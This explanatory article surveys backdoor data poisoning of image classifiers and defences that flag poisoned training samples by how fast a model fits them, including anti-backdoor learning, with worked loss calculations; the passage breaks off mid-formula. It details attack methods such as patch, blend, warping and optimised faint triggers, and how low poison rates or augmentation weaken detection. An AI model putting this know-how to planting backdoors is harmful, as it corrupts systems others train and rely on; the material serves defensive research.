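# Finding poisoned training samples by how fast a model fits them

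## How poisoned training data creates a backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Inputs without the trigger get the usual answers. An attacker can plant a backdoor without modifying the model directly, by adding altered examples, called poisoned samples, to the data on which somebody else will train it. This technique is called data poisoning. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Some defences repair the trained model or screen its inputs in use. Others act during training, and many of these rely on fast fitting, the tendency of models to fit poisoned samples sooner than clean ones.

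### A patch and a wrong label

Researchers most often study backdoors on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes such as birds, trucks and horses. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced the oldest form of the attack on this dataset. A typical poisoned sample was an ordinary picture, such as one of a truck, with a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner and the false label "bird". Seventy-five such samples, 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant the backdoor. The trained network then classified new pictures with the patch as "bird", which is called the target label.

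The attack also works on physical objects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of American traffic signs that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. A buyer who checks such a model on held-out pictures will not notice the backdoor, because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

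### What training does with the altered images

A classifier computes one score per class for each picture and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training loss measures how badly these probabilities match the label that came with the picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −Σ q(k) ln p(k), where p(k) is the probability the model gives to class k, and q(k) is 1 for the given label and 0 for all other classes. Every term but one vanishes, which leaves

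loss = −ln p(given label).

| Model's output for a picture labelled "bird" | Probability of "bird" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Unsure, all ten classes equally likely | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Wrong, confident in another class | 0.01 | 4.61 |

This formula uses the label in the data set, even if that label is wrong. Suppose a half-trained model that recognises trucks well is shown the truck with the patch and the label "bird". It gives "bird" a probability of 0.01, so the loss is 4.61, even though the model has identified the picture correctly. Once the model learns to associate the patch with "bird", the probability rises to 0.99 and the loss drops to 0.01.

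In a gradient step, the training program calculates how to change each of the network's parameters to lower the loss on a small batch of samples, then adjusts them all slightly in that direction. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With batches of 50, the size Turner and colleagues used, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 1,000 steps.

With cross-entropy loss, each sample pushes up the score of its given label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label, so the samples it gets wrong push hardest. For the mislabelled truck, 1 − p is 0.99, and for a picture the model already fits, it is 0.01. The poisoned pictures show trucks, horses and ships, and share only the patch. A training step that ties the patch to "bird" therefore lowers the loss on all of them together, and it does not raise the loss on clean pictures, which have no patch. The network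 could in principle memorise each poisoned picture separately, but the backdoor's high success on pictures outside the training set shows that the network learns the general rule and is not just memorising examples.

Gu and colleagues looked for the rule inside their networks. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to recognising the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

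### Changed labels and correct labels

A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to pictures of other classes and changes their labels to the target label. Anyone who checks the data can see that a truck labelled "bird" is wrong, and a model trained without the trigger tends to have a high loss on such images. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, while 300 images drawn at random would contain fewer than one on average. If a model trains on the poisoned samples themselves, it fits them quickly and their loss soon becomes low.

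A clean-label attack alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. This also makes the backdoor harder to create, because a model can learn to label a picture "bird" from the bird itself and ignore the trigger.

Six attacks recur in the experiments on these defences. The first four in this list change labels, and the last two do not.

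- BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, puts a small solid patch in a fixed place on the picture.
- Blend lays a faint second picture or a random pattern over the whole image. It comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.
- The input-aware attack gives every picture a pattern of its own. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, showed that a pattern copied onto a different picture usually fails to set off the backdoor.
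- WaNet adds nothing to the picture but bends it slightly, as uneven glass would. In a test with human viewers by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, 38.6% of the warped pictures fooled the viewers, against 8.7% of pictures with a patch.
- SIG draws faint wave-like stripes across pictures of the target class. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, found that it needs a larger share of poisoned samples than attacks that change labels.
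- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues uses pictures of the target class with a small patch in one or all four corners. A slight distortion makes their real content harder for a model to recognise.

Some attacks also include cover samples, training pictures that carry the trigger but keep their correct label.

### What the attacker and the defender control

The defences all assume that the attacker can change part of the training data, including labels, before training begins, but nothing else. The defender controls everything after that, including the network's architecture, the loss and the number of epochs, but does not know whether any of the data are poisoned, how much is poisoned, or what the trigger and target label are. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem this way. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022)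 and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use the same division of control.

One assumption that varies is whether the defender has any data known to be clean. Zhu and colleagues give the defender only the suspect set. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of clean images, by default 30 per class. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10, few enough to check by hand, but some defences do without them, so comparisons between methods have to allow for the difference.

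*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) tests its defence against three attacks, assuming that the attacker can alter only the training data. The papers that introduced those attacks gave the attacker more control. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest contractor who trains the model and hands it over, and Nguyen and Tran let the attacker run the training for both WaNet and the input-aware attack. The success rates in the original papers may therefore not carry over to the defence experiments.

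The defender does not know how much of the data is poisoned, if any. There is therefore no obvious percentage to choose for a rule such as "discard the most suspicious 5%", since the true amount could be 10% or nothing. Most data sets may well be clean, and Li and colleagues point out that a careless defence would then discard valuable data for no benefit.

### Counting the poison

The poison rate is the number of poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set. Studies of clean-label attacks often give the share of the target class instead, which on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, is ten times the poison rate. For example, a poison rate of 2.5% is 1,250 images, or 25% of the bird class if all of them are birds. The amounts of poison Turner and colleagues tried with their label-consistent attack convert as follows.

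| Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Share of the whole set (poison rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

A clean-label attack on one class of CIFAR-10 can poison at most 10% of the data set, but a dirty-label attack can poison more. A dirty-label attack also enlarges the target class, because it relabels images from other classes. If it relabels 1,250 images as "bird", that class grows to 6,250 images, of which 20% are poisoned, compared with 25% when a clean-label attack poisons the same number.

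The poison rate within a target class and the poisoned share of the whole training set differ by a factor that depends on the number of classes. Zhao and Wressnegger used a poison rate of 10% for most attacks, but for the label-consistent attack they poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. That is 5% of the whole set on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The share of the whole set is what matters to a defence that ranks all samples together, and by that measure the poison was ten times rarer on Tiny ImageNet, even though the entire target class was poisoned.

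Attackers have reason to keep the poisoning rate low. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) quotes a 2024 estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a data set costs about $10 and poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000. The paper treats a rate of 10% as unrealistic in practice. Attackers also don't need a rate that high. Li and colleagues measured six attacks on CIFAR-10, and four succeeded almost every time at a rate of 0.5%. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of some 600,000, a rate below 0.01%.

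### Measuring the attack and the defence

Two numbers describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that it classifies correctly. For CIFAR-10, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, give 93.65% for a standard network trained normally. The attack success rate is the share of test pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target label once they carry the trigger:

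attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ],

where f is the model, T adds the trigger to picture x, y is the picture's true class and t is the target label. With "bird" as the target, the test uses the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures that show something else. If the model calls 8,910 of them birds, the rate is 99%.

The condition y ≠ t matters when rates are low. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula over all test pictures, so a model without any backdoor would score around 10% because it recognises real birds. With the birds left out, its score is the share of other pictures it mistakes for birds, typically about 1%. A good defence brings the attack success rate down to about that level and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

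A method's detection rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and it depends heavily on the poison rate. Yang and colleagues report an average detection rate above 99.5% and an average false alarm rate below 2%. If 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, a detector with rates of exactly 99.5% and 2% would flag about 2,488 of them along with 950 clean images, for a precision of 72%. With 500 poisoned images, precision would fall to 33%. With 50, it would be under 5%, because roughly 1,000 of the 1,050 flagged images would be clean.

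Missed samples can be more dangerous than false alarms, which remove some clean data that a large data set can usually spare. A detector that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned images leaves 250 in place, about 0.5% of the training set. At that poisoning rate, four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues measured still succeeded nearly every time.

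## Why models tend to fit poisoned samples first

The claim that models fit poisoned samples first comes in three versions, and each leads to a different test.

- At a chosen epoch, poisoned samples have a lower loss than clean samples. A defence can sort the training set by loss once and inspect the bottom of the list.
- Between two points in training, the loss falls further on poisoned samples. A defence has to record the loss twice and subtract.
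- Poisoned samples have a low loss compared with a reference, such as the loss of pictures known to be clean or the loss under another model. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) loosens this version to catch slow poison too, by flagging any sample whose losses over many epochs differ from those of clean samples.

If training starts from random weights, sorting by loss and sorting by the fall in loss give nearly the same order. With ten classes, every sample starts near a loss of 2.30, so the sample whose loss has fallen furthest also has the lowest loss. The two orders differ once the model has learned something. Suppose a half-trained model's loss on a truck labelled "bird" falls from 4.61 to 1.5 over a few steps, while its loss on a clean picture falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The truck's loss has fallen much further but is still higher.

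### What the loss curves show

Li and colleagues provided the first broad evidence for fast fitting. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, on each poisoned set. In all nine cases, the average loss dropped much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few epochs. The poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs for six attacks: BadNets, Blend, the input-aware attack, the label-consistent attack, Trojan (which uses a watermark-like pattern) and DFST (which changes the style of the picture).

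The three slower attacks were SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack. The last two choose their changes by how they affect the network's internal representation of a picture. SIG leaves labels correct, but so does the label-consistent attack, which was among the six fast ones, so correct labels alone do not explain the delay. If the 10% poisoning rate for SIG and the label-consistent attack refers to the whole training set, as it does for the other attacks, then each altered every picture in the target class, which few real attackers could do.

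Li and colleagues also tested BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at each higher rate. They repeated the comparison between poisoned and clean samples at a 10% rate with BadNets, Trojan and Blend, using a set of traffic signs and a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *DLP* (2024) later reported a similar result with the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy early in training was higher on the poisoned samples.

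*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) had earlier reported the opposite. With 250 backdoor samples in CIFAR-10, the model was more accurate on clean samples than on backdoor samples in the early epochs. The paper's defence therefore repeatedly trains on the samples with the lowest loss and leaves out the rest. If models fit poisoned samples first, this defence keeps the poisoned samples.

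Li and colleagues replied that the earlier work had looked only at simple BadNets attacks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because BadNets was one of the six attacks that reached almost zero loss within two epochs in their own experiment. A more obvious difference is the amount of poison, since Shen and Sanghavi's 250 samples are 0.5% of the training set, a twentieth of the rate that Li and colleagues used for their nine curves. Nobody has repeated the two experiments with only the rate changed, but the effect of the rate on BadNets also suggests that it contributes to the different results.

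Even when 10% of the samples are poisoned, the gap in loss between poisoned and clean samples does not last. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained a model normally for 20 epochs and took the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. Only 26% of those 500 pictures were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random draw, because by then the model had fitted many clean pictures just as well. The share was 21% on the ImageNet subset but 89% on traffic signs. The loss curves are also averages, and some poisoned samples keep a high loss while the average is low. Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap before they isolate any samples.

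### One feature, one label and aligned gradients

The usual explanation is that poisoned samples share an easily detected feature and all have the same label. Their gradients therefore point in similar directions and add up, while the gradients of clean samples partly cancel.

The premise that a trigger is easy to learn rests on research into simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to use the simplest features that reduce the training loss. According to work summarised in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), two properties decide which feature a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A fixed trigger is high in both. In a dirty-label attack without cover samples, every training picture with the trigger has the target label, so the trigger predicts that label perfectly. The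 trigger is also easy to extract, because a solid patch in a fixed corner looks the same in every picture, whereas trucks, for example, vary in colour, angle and background.

The input-aware attack fits this explanation less neatly because it has no single patch to find, yet the loss on its samples was also near zero after two epochs. The network presumably detects something the generated patterns have in common, so "one shared feature" has to include features that a person could not point to in the picture.

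*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* shows the role of simplicity more clearly by adding a shallow branch to a deep network, which gives the model a short and a long route to its answer. At the start of training, the model did not favour the short route for either clean or poisoned samples. The shallow branch then fitted the trigger sooner than the deep branch, and most of the error signal from poisoned samples began to pass through it. Once the shallow branch had lowered the loss on these samples, little signal remained to teach the deep branch the trigger. Without further intervention, though, the deep branch eventually memorised the backdoor too.

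Poisoned images of a truck, a horse and a ship all train the model to raise its score for "bird", because they share that label, while the clean versions train it to raise three different scores.

Wu and colleagues tested the premise about gradients directly. They trained PreAct-ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with the Blend attack, and computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter:

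ratio = (mean gradient)² / (variance of the gradient across samples).

Suppose four samples give one parameter the gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 1.0 and the variance is 0.02, so the ratio of the squared mean to the variance is 50. If the gradients are instead 2, −2, 1 and −0.6, they are larger in magnitude on average, but the parameter hardly moves because they mostly cancel out. Their mean is 0.1 and their variance is about 2.3, so the ratio is about 0.004.

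Wu and colleagues found that the ratio was much larger among poisoned samples than among clean ones at every poison rate and trigger strength they tried, especially in the early epochs. The gradients of poisoned samples were also longer. They attribute this to the variety of the source pictures, all of which training has to move to one class. Wrong labels would also lengthen the gradients.

In these measurements, the explanation no longer held at a poison rate of 0.1%. The poisoned gradients were still long and well aligned, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates. With batches of 50, the average batch contains five poisoned pictures at a rate of 10%, but at 0.1% there is only one poisoned picture in every 20 batches on average.

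Another measurement fits this account. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model's prediction for a training sample matched its label in one epoch but not in the next. Such forgetting became rarer among poisoned samples as the poison rate and trigger strength rose, but it was rarer than among clean samples only when both were large.

The evidence is correlational. Wu and colleagues did not test whether fast fitting disappears when the alignment is removed and everything else is held fixed, and they recorded gradients only for the Blend attack.

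### A worked example with one training step

A small calculation illustrates how the poison rate and trigger strength trade off, though it leaves out most of what a real network does.

In a simple example, a linear classifier with K classes starts with all its weights at zero. For each class, it multiplies every input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, called a logit. Each picture has one input, with strength s, that marks its true class. A share r of the training pictures are poisoned, which means they also have a trigger of strength a on a separate input and are given the target label.

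At the start the model gives every class a probability of 1/K. In one step over the full training set, the weight from an input to a class changes by the learning rate η times the average of

(1 if the sample has that label, otherwise 0, minus 1/K) × (strength of the input).

For the trigger and the target class, only the poisoned share r contributes to the average. Each poisoned sample adds (1 − 1/K) × a, so the weight rises by η × r × (1 − 1/K) × a. When the model then sees a picture with the trigger, it multiplies this weight by a once more:

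rise in the target logit from the trigger = η (1 − 1/K) × r × a².

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary class feature, which about 1/K of the pictures have:

rise in the class logit from its feature ≈ η (1 − 1/K) × (1/K) × s².

The second result is approximate because it ignores the few pictures the attacker moved from one class to another. Dividing the first result by the second gives K × r × (a/s)². With ten classes and a trigger as strong as a class feature, the two results are equal at a poison rate of 10%, when there are as many poisoned pictures as pictures in a class.

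The table below uses ten classes and sets η × s² to 1. Every loss starts at 2.30, and the poisoned picture is a truck labelled "bird".

| Poison rate | Trigger strength compared with class feature | Logit rise from trigger | Logit rise from class feature | Loss on poisoned truck | Loss on clean truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | equal | 0.090 | 0.090 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| 10% | 3 times | 0.810 | 0.090 | 1.55 | 2.21 |
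| 0.3% | equal | 0.003 | 0.090 | 2.31 | 2.21 |
| 0.3% | 3 times | 0.024 | 0.090 | 2.29 | 2.21 |

When the trigger is three times as strong as the class feature, the model fits poisoned samples clearly faster than clean ones at a poisoning rate of 10%, but more slowly at 0.3%. At 0.3%, the trigger would have to be about 5.8 times as strong as the class feature for the model to fit both equally fast. With the weaker trigger at that rate, the loss on the poisoned truck rises slightly, because the step has trained the model to recognise trucks and this truck is labelled "bird".

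At 0.3%, the model can still learn the trigger, but late in training. As it fits the clean pictures, their errors shrink and they contribute less to the gradient. The model still gets the poisoned pictures wrong, so their contribution stays near full strength. *When Data Imbalance Helps* describes the same mechanism for ordinary shortcuts. Once a model has fitted the majority of examples that agree with a shortcut, the minority that contradict it account for a larger part of the remaining gradient.

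The calculation probably understates how early real networks learn a trigger. It gives the classifier a ready-made "truck" input, but a real network has to build one from the pixels of widely varying pictures, over several layers. It has to build much less to detect a patch. The break-even rate in a deep network may therefore be well below the one in the example, and it will depend on the trigger, the architecture and how the training pictures are processed.

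### What theory says about rate and trigger strength

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) is a theoretical study of how strong a trigger has to be to reach a given attack success rate. It derives the same product of poison rate and squared strength in a different way, then shows how that product changes when the model can learn a new feature. The data consist of two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. Because π is a fraction of the source class only, the poison rate in the whole training set is π/2.

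The model is a single neuron with a linear part and a squared part:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The direction u determines which feature the neuron squares, and β determines how much that feature counts. Without the squared part, the model is an ordinary linear classifier. Seddik and Seddik prove that the attack success rate on the linear model depends on the amount of poison π and the trigger strength α only through πα², in the limit of very little poison and for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to succeed equally often.

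In the version with feature learning, u points as closely along the trigger as possible after adjusting for the natural spread of the data. Poisoning then makes β nonzero, and the neuron becomes a trigger detector. Its response and the weight that training gives it both grow with the square of α, so the deciding quantity becomes πα⁴. If the amount of poison falls to a hundredth, the trigger must be only about 3.2 times as strong to compensate. For a cut from 10% to 0.3%, the factor is about 2.4, compared with 5.8 in the linear case.

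In one comparison, Seddik and Seddik trained on points drawn from Gaussian clouds with the means and spread of two classes of handwritten digits, rather than on the digit images. With π at 1%, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared feature and 15% without it. In a separate experiment, a neural network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger than the same network with its features effectively frozen.

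The theorems do not address which samples a model fits first. They fix the direction u in advance and then take the weights that minimise the squared error exactly, so there are no epochs and therefore no early phase of training. When Seddik and Seddik also trained u by gradient descent, it reached between 60% and 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger. This supports using u to describe the finished model, but it does not show how soon the alignment appears.

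Feature learning could help a defence based on fast fitting, because it makes a trigger easier to learn and so could speed up fitting. It could also weaken the defence, because it lets attacks succeed with too little poison to have much influence on the first training steps.

### Strength per sample and per unit of weight

Two other lines of work describe backdoors with words such as "strong" and "fast". People sometimes cite them to support the claim that models fit poisoned samples quickly, but neither measures time in epochs.

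In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is a feature of the data, and that no general test can separate it from natural features. They added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The resulting model tended to classify pictures as cats when a hat was added. Some natural features work as triggers without any poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier work found a similar effect for antlers and the class "deer" on CIFAR-10.

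A defender therefore has to assume something about the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the average output of models on samples with a feature when exactly k other training samples have that feature. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the given label. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

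the improvement from one more such sample.

The case for assuming that a model's response to the attacker's trigger climbs more steeply than its response to any other feature starts from the mean value theorem. Let g(n) be the model's performance on triggered samples when its training set contains n poisoned samples. Without poison, the model does badly on triggered samples, so g(0) is low. If an attack with p poisoned samples works, g(p) is high, so g must climb steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If the curve for some other feature climbed more steeply, that feature would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's feature first.

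The argument shows that the curve is steep somewhere, but a defender still has to choose where to measure. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each of eight attack settings on CIFAR-10, generally on random halves of the training set. In seven settings, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean samples with scores of 97 or more, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the eighth, a dirty-label attack at 5% poisoning, the score was only 60.9, even though the attack cut accuracy on triggered pictures to 13%. Half of the poison was already enough for the attack to work, so one more poisoned sample changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. When the models were trained on random 30% subsets instead, the curve was still climbing and the score rose to 99.3.

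A feature's strength, in the sense of Khaddaj and colleagues, can fall as fitting speed rises. Adding more poison makes the loss fall faster per epoch, as the BadNets curves showed, but it also makes each additional sample less important. Evidence that a trigger is the strongest feature in this sense therefore does not establish that a model learns it early.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, came closer to a measure of speed. They gave the loss on poisoned samples a weight β between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β in the neuron above, and found the best model for each value:

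total loss = loss on clean samples + β × loss on poisoned samples + penalty for complexity.

They then plotted the loss on triggered test pictures against β, the weight that training gives the poison. A steep drop near zero means that a model picks up the backdoor even when that weight is very small. The drop was steeper with more poison, with larger or more visible triggers, and with more flexible models. Some models with a strong complexity penalty stayed accurate on clean pictures and largely resisted the backdoor.

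More poison and stronger triggers also speed up fitting in the loss curves of Wu and colleagues, so a common cause is plausible. But the slope is a poor guide to how often an attack on a deep network succeeds. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned an 18-layer network for ten epochs on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Near β = 0, they estimated the same slope with 5% poison as with 15%, 0.9955 on a scale that ends at 1, although the attacks succeeded on 42% and 88% of triggered test pictures respectively.

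### Does a strong attack have to be a fast one?

Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot avoid fast fitting. An attacker wants a high success rate from little poison, so the trigger must be easy to learn, which makes the loss on poisoned samples fall quickly. On this view, a trigger that was harder to learn would make the attack harder to detect, but the attack would also be less effective or need more poison.

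Their nine loss curves support this argument, since the loss tended to drop faster for attacks with higher success rates. However, all nine attacks used the same high poisoning rate of 10%. The argument also doesn't show that poisoned samples are fitted first. An attack succeeds if the model has learned the trigger by the end of training, so the poisoned loss must eventually become low, but it doesn't have to be lower than the clean loss in the second epoch.

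Wu and colleagues compared loss curves for BadNets, Blend and SIG at various poison rates, and for Blend and SIG also at various trigger strengths. In most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and the difference grew with the poison rate and trigger strength. In some BadNets cases, however, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned samples, even though the finished models still had high attack success rates.

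Wu and colleagues suspect data augmentation, the random changes made to training pictures to give a model more variety. These changes may remove a small patch. Random cropping is a common example, and Li and colleagues used it in other parts of their work, with four pixels of padding on each side of the picture. With this padding, 25 of the 81 possible crops (31%) keep all of a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the extreme corner, another 30% keep part of it, and the rest remove it. A Blend pattern covers the entire picture, so no crop can remove it.

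| | Li and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-16-1 | PreAct-ResNet18 |
| Augmentation while recording the curves | None | Yes |
| BadNets samples compared with clean ones | Faster | Slower in some cases |

The comparison supports their suspicion but does not confirm it, because the networks also differ. A simple test would be to repeat the BadNets runs without augmentation, but Wu and colleagues do not report one. Their gradient measurements cover only Blend, so they cannot settle the question either. If augmentation is the cause, the exception is important because most people who train image classifiers use augmentation and BadNets is the simplest attack.

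An attack can work even when the model never fits most of the poisoned training samples. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) trained a network to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10. They optimised the poisoned pictures beforehand, using a kernel model (a mathematical approximation of how the network learns) to predict the effect of each change. This mostly made the trigger fainter in the training pictures, while the test pictures kept the full trigger.

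Their analysis of the kernel model suggests why this works. Each optimised picture is very close to a clean one but has the opposite label. To fit both, the model has to respond sharply to the small difference between them. The full trigger at test time is a much larger step in the same direction, so even a partial fit can be enough to change the answer.

| Optimised poisoned samples | Poisoned training samples assigned to the target label | Triggered test pictures assigned to the target label |
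|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 65.2% | 72.1% |
| 30 | 94.2% | 90.7% |

The network assigned 5.5% of triggered test pictures to the target label when trained without poison, and 7.6% when trained with three ordinary poisoned samples. Three optimised samples raised the rate to 35.2%, although the trained network still gave those samples their original class about 94% of the time. That success rate is weak by the standards of this field. With 30 samples it was 91%, but the network also fitted nearly all of the poison. The attacker knew the whole training set in these runs. In another test with ten samples, the attack still worked, though less often, when the attacker knew only a quarter of the data.

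## Isolating and unlearning the samples with the lowest loss

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), a defence developed by Li and colleagues, relies on the fact that models fit poisoned samples quickly. Early in training, it sets aside a small group of samples that are very likely poisoned, without trying to find them all. At the end of training, it uses that group to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

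If the defender knew which samples were poisoned, training could simply minimise

average loss on clean samples − average loss on poisoned samples.

Because of the minus sign, training would lower the loss on clean samples and raise it on poisoned ones. The defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so ABL uses the samples with the lowest loss instead. In the experiments, a run of 100 epochs had these stages.

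| Epochs | Training data | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | All samples, without augmentation | Holds each sample's loss near 0.5 |
| End of 20 | All samples | Isolates the 1% with the lowest loss |
| 21–80 | All samples, with augmentation | Ordinary training |
| 81–100 | Isolated 1% and remaining 99% | Raises the loss on the isolated samples and lowers it on the rest |

The formulas in the paper cover only the threshold stage and the unlearning stage. Li and colleagues describe the 60 epochs of ordinary training between them in the experimental details, and explain that these epochs help to recover clean accuracy. They use the full data set, including the poisoned samples, so the model presumably learns the backdoor thoroughly before unlearning it.

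### Holding the loss near a threshold

To keep the gap between clean and poisoned loss from closing, ABL changes the loss that training minimises:

training loss = sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ.

Here ℓ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of one sample and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. When ℓ is above γ, the sign is +1 and training proceeds as usual. When ℓ is below γ, the sign is −1 and training minimises −ℓ, which raises the sample's loss. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label, so the model cannot assign a very high probability to the labels of ordinary pictures.

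To calculate the effect of one step, suppose that it moves each picture's ten class scores along that picture's own gradient, with a step size of 1, and that the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally.

| Picture | Loss before | Sign | Strength of the push (1 − p) | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, not yet learned | 1.20 | + | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Clean, already learned | 0.30 | − | 0.26 | 0.38 |
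| Poisoned, learned very well | 0.0100 | − | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

In ordinary training, the loss on the second picture would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.23. With the threshold, it rises towards 0.5, while the loss on the first picture falls towards 0.5. The loss on the poisoned picture hardly changes because the push on it is only 0.01.

The formula pushes the loss of clean and poisoned samples alike back towards 0.5. Li and colleagues argue that poisoned samples escape because their loss drops so much faster. The calculation suggests that their loss might also stay low because a few large steps can carry it far below the threshold, where the push back up is very small. Poisoned samples still above 0.5 help too, since every step that lowers their loss strengthens the link between trigger and target label for all the others. The push back up never disappears entirely, so the formula alone does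 not guarantee that clean and poisoned samples separate. Separation depends on the step size and the number of epochs, and the evidence for it is experimental.

A loss threshold that is too high keeps the model from learning the clean task, while one that is too low may not separate clean and poisoned samples. Li and colleagues chose 0.5 because most attacks easily push the loss on poisoned samples below that value. They also tried 1.0 and 1.5 with BadNets on CIFAR-10. The gap between clean and poisoned loss grew with the threshold, but training fluctuated more at 1.5.

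### How pure the isolated group is

In tests by Li and colleagues, the threshold made poisoned samples a much larger share of the isolated 1%. The table compares the precision with the threshold at epoch 20 to the figures given earlier for ordinary training, all for BadNets at a poison rate of 10%.

| Data set | Samples isolated | Precision with ordinary training | Precision with a threshold of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 |
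|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 26% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | about 390 | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | about 120 | 21% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. Even with perfect precision, the detection rate was only 10%, because 4,500 poisoned images remained in the rest of the data.

This is easier than finding all the poison, because only the 500 poisoned images that the model fits best have to rank below every clean image in loss. Any of the other 4,500 can have a high loss, which would spoil an attempt to remove all the poison but does no harm at this stage. The isolation stage also runs without augmentation, so random crops cannot remove a small patch from an image.

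The precision figures in the table cover only BadNets. Li and colleagues also compared ABL with two older detectors on six attacks on CIFAR-10. Both detectors examine a network's internal representation of each picture. Activation clustering looks for separate groups among these representations, and spectral signature analysis looks for outliers. ABL had the highest precision on all six attacks. The older detectors did well on BadNets and Trojan but poorly on the other four.

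The exact form of the threshold seems to matter little. Li and colleagues replaced it with the flooding loss, which other researchers had proposed against overfitting:

flooding loss = |ℓ − b| + b,

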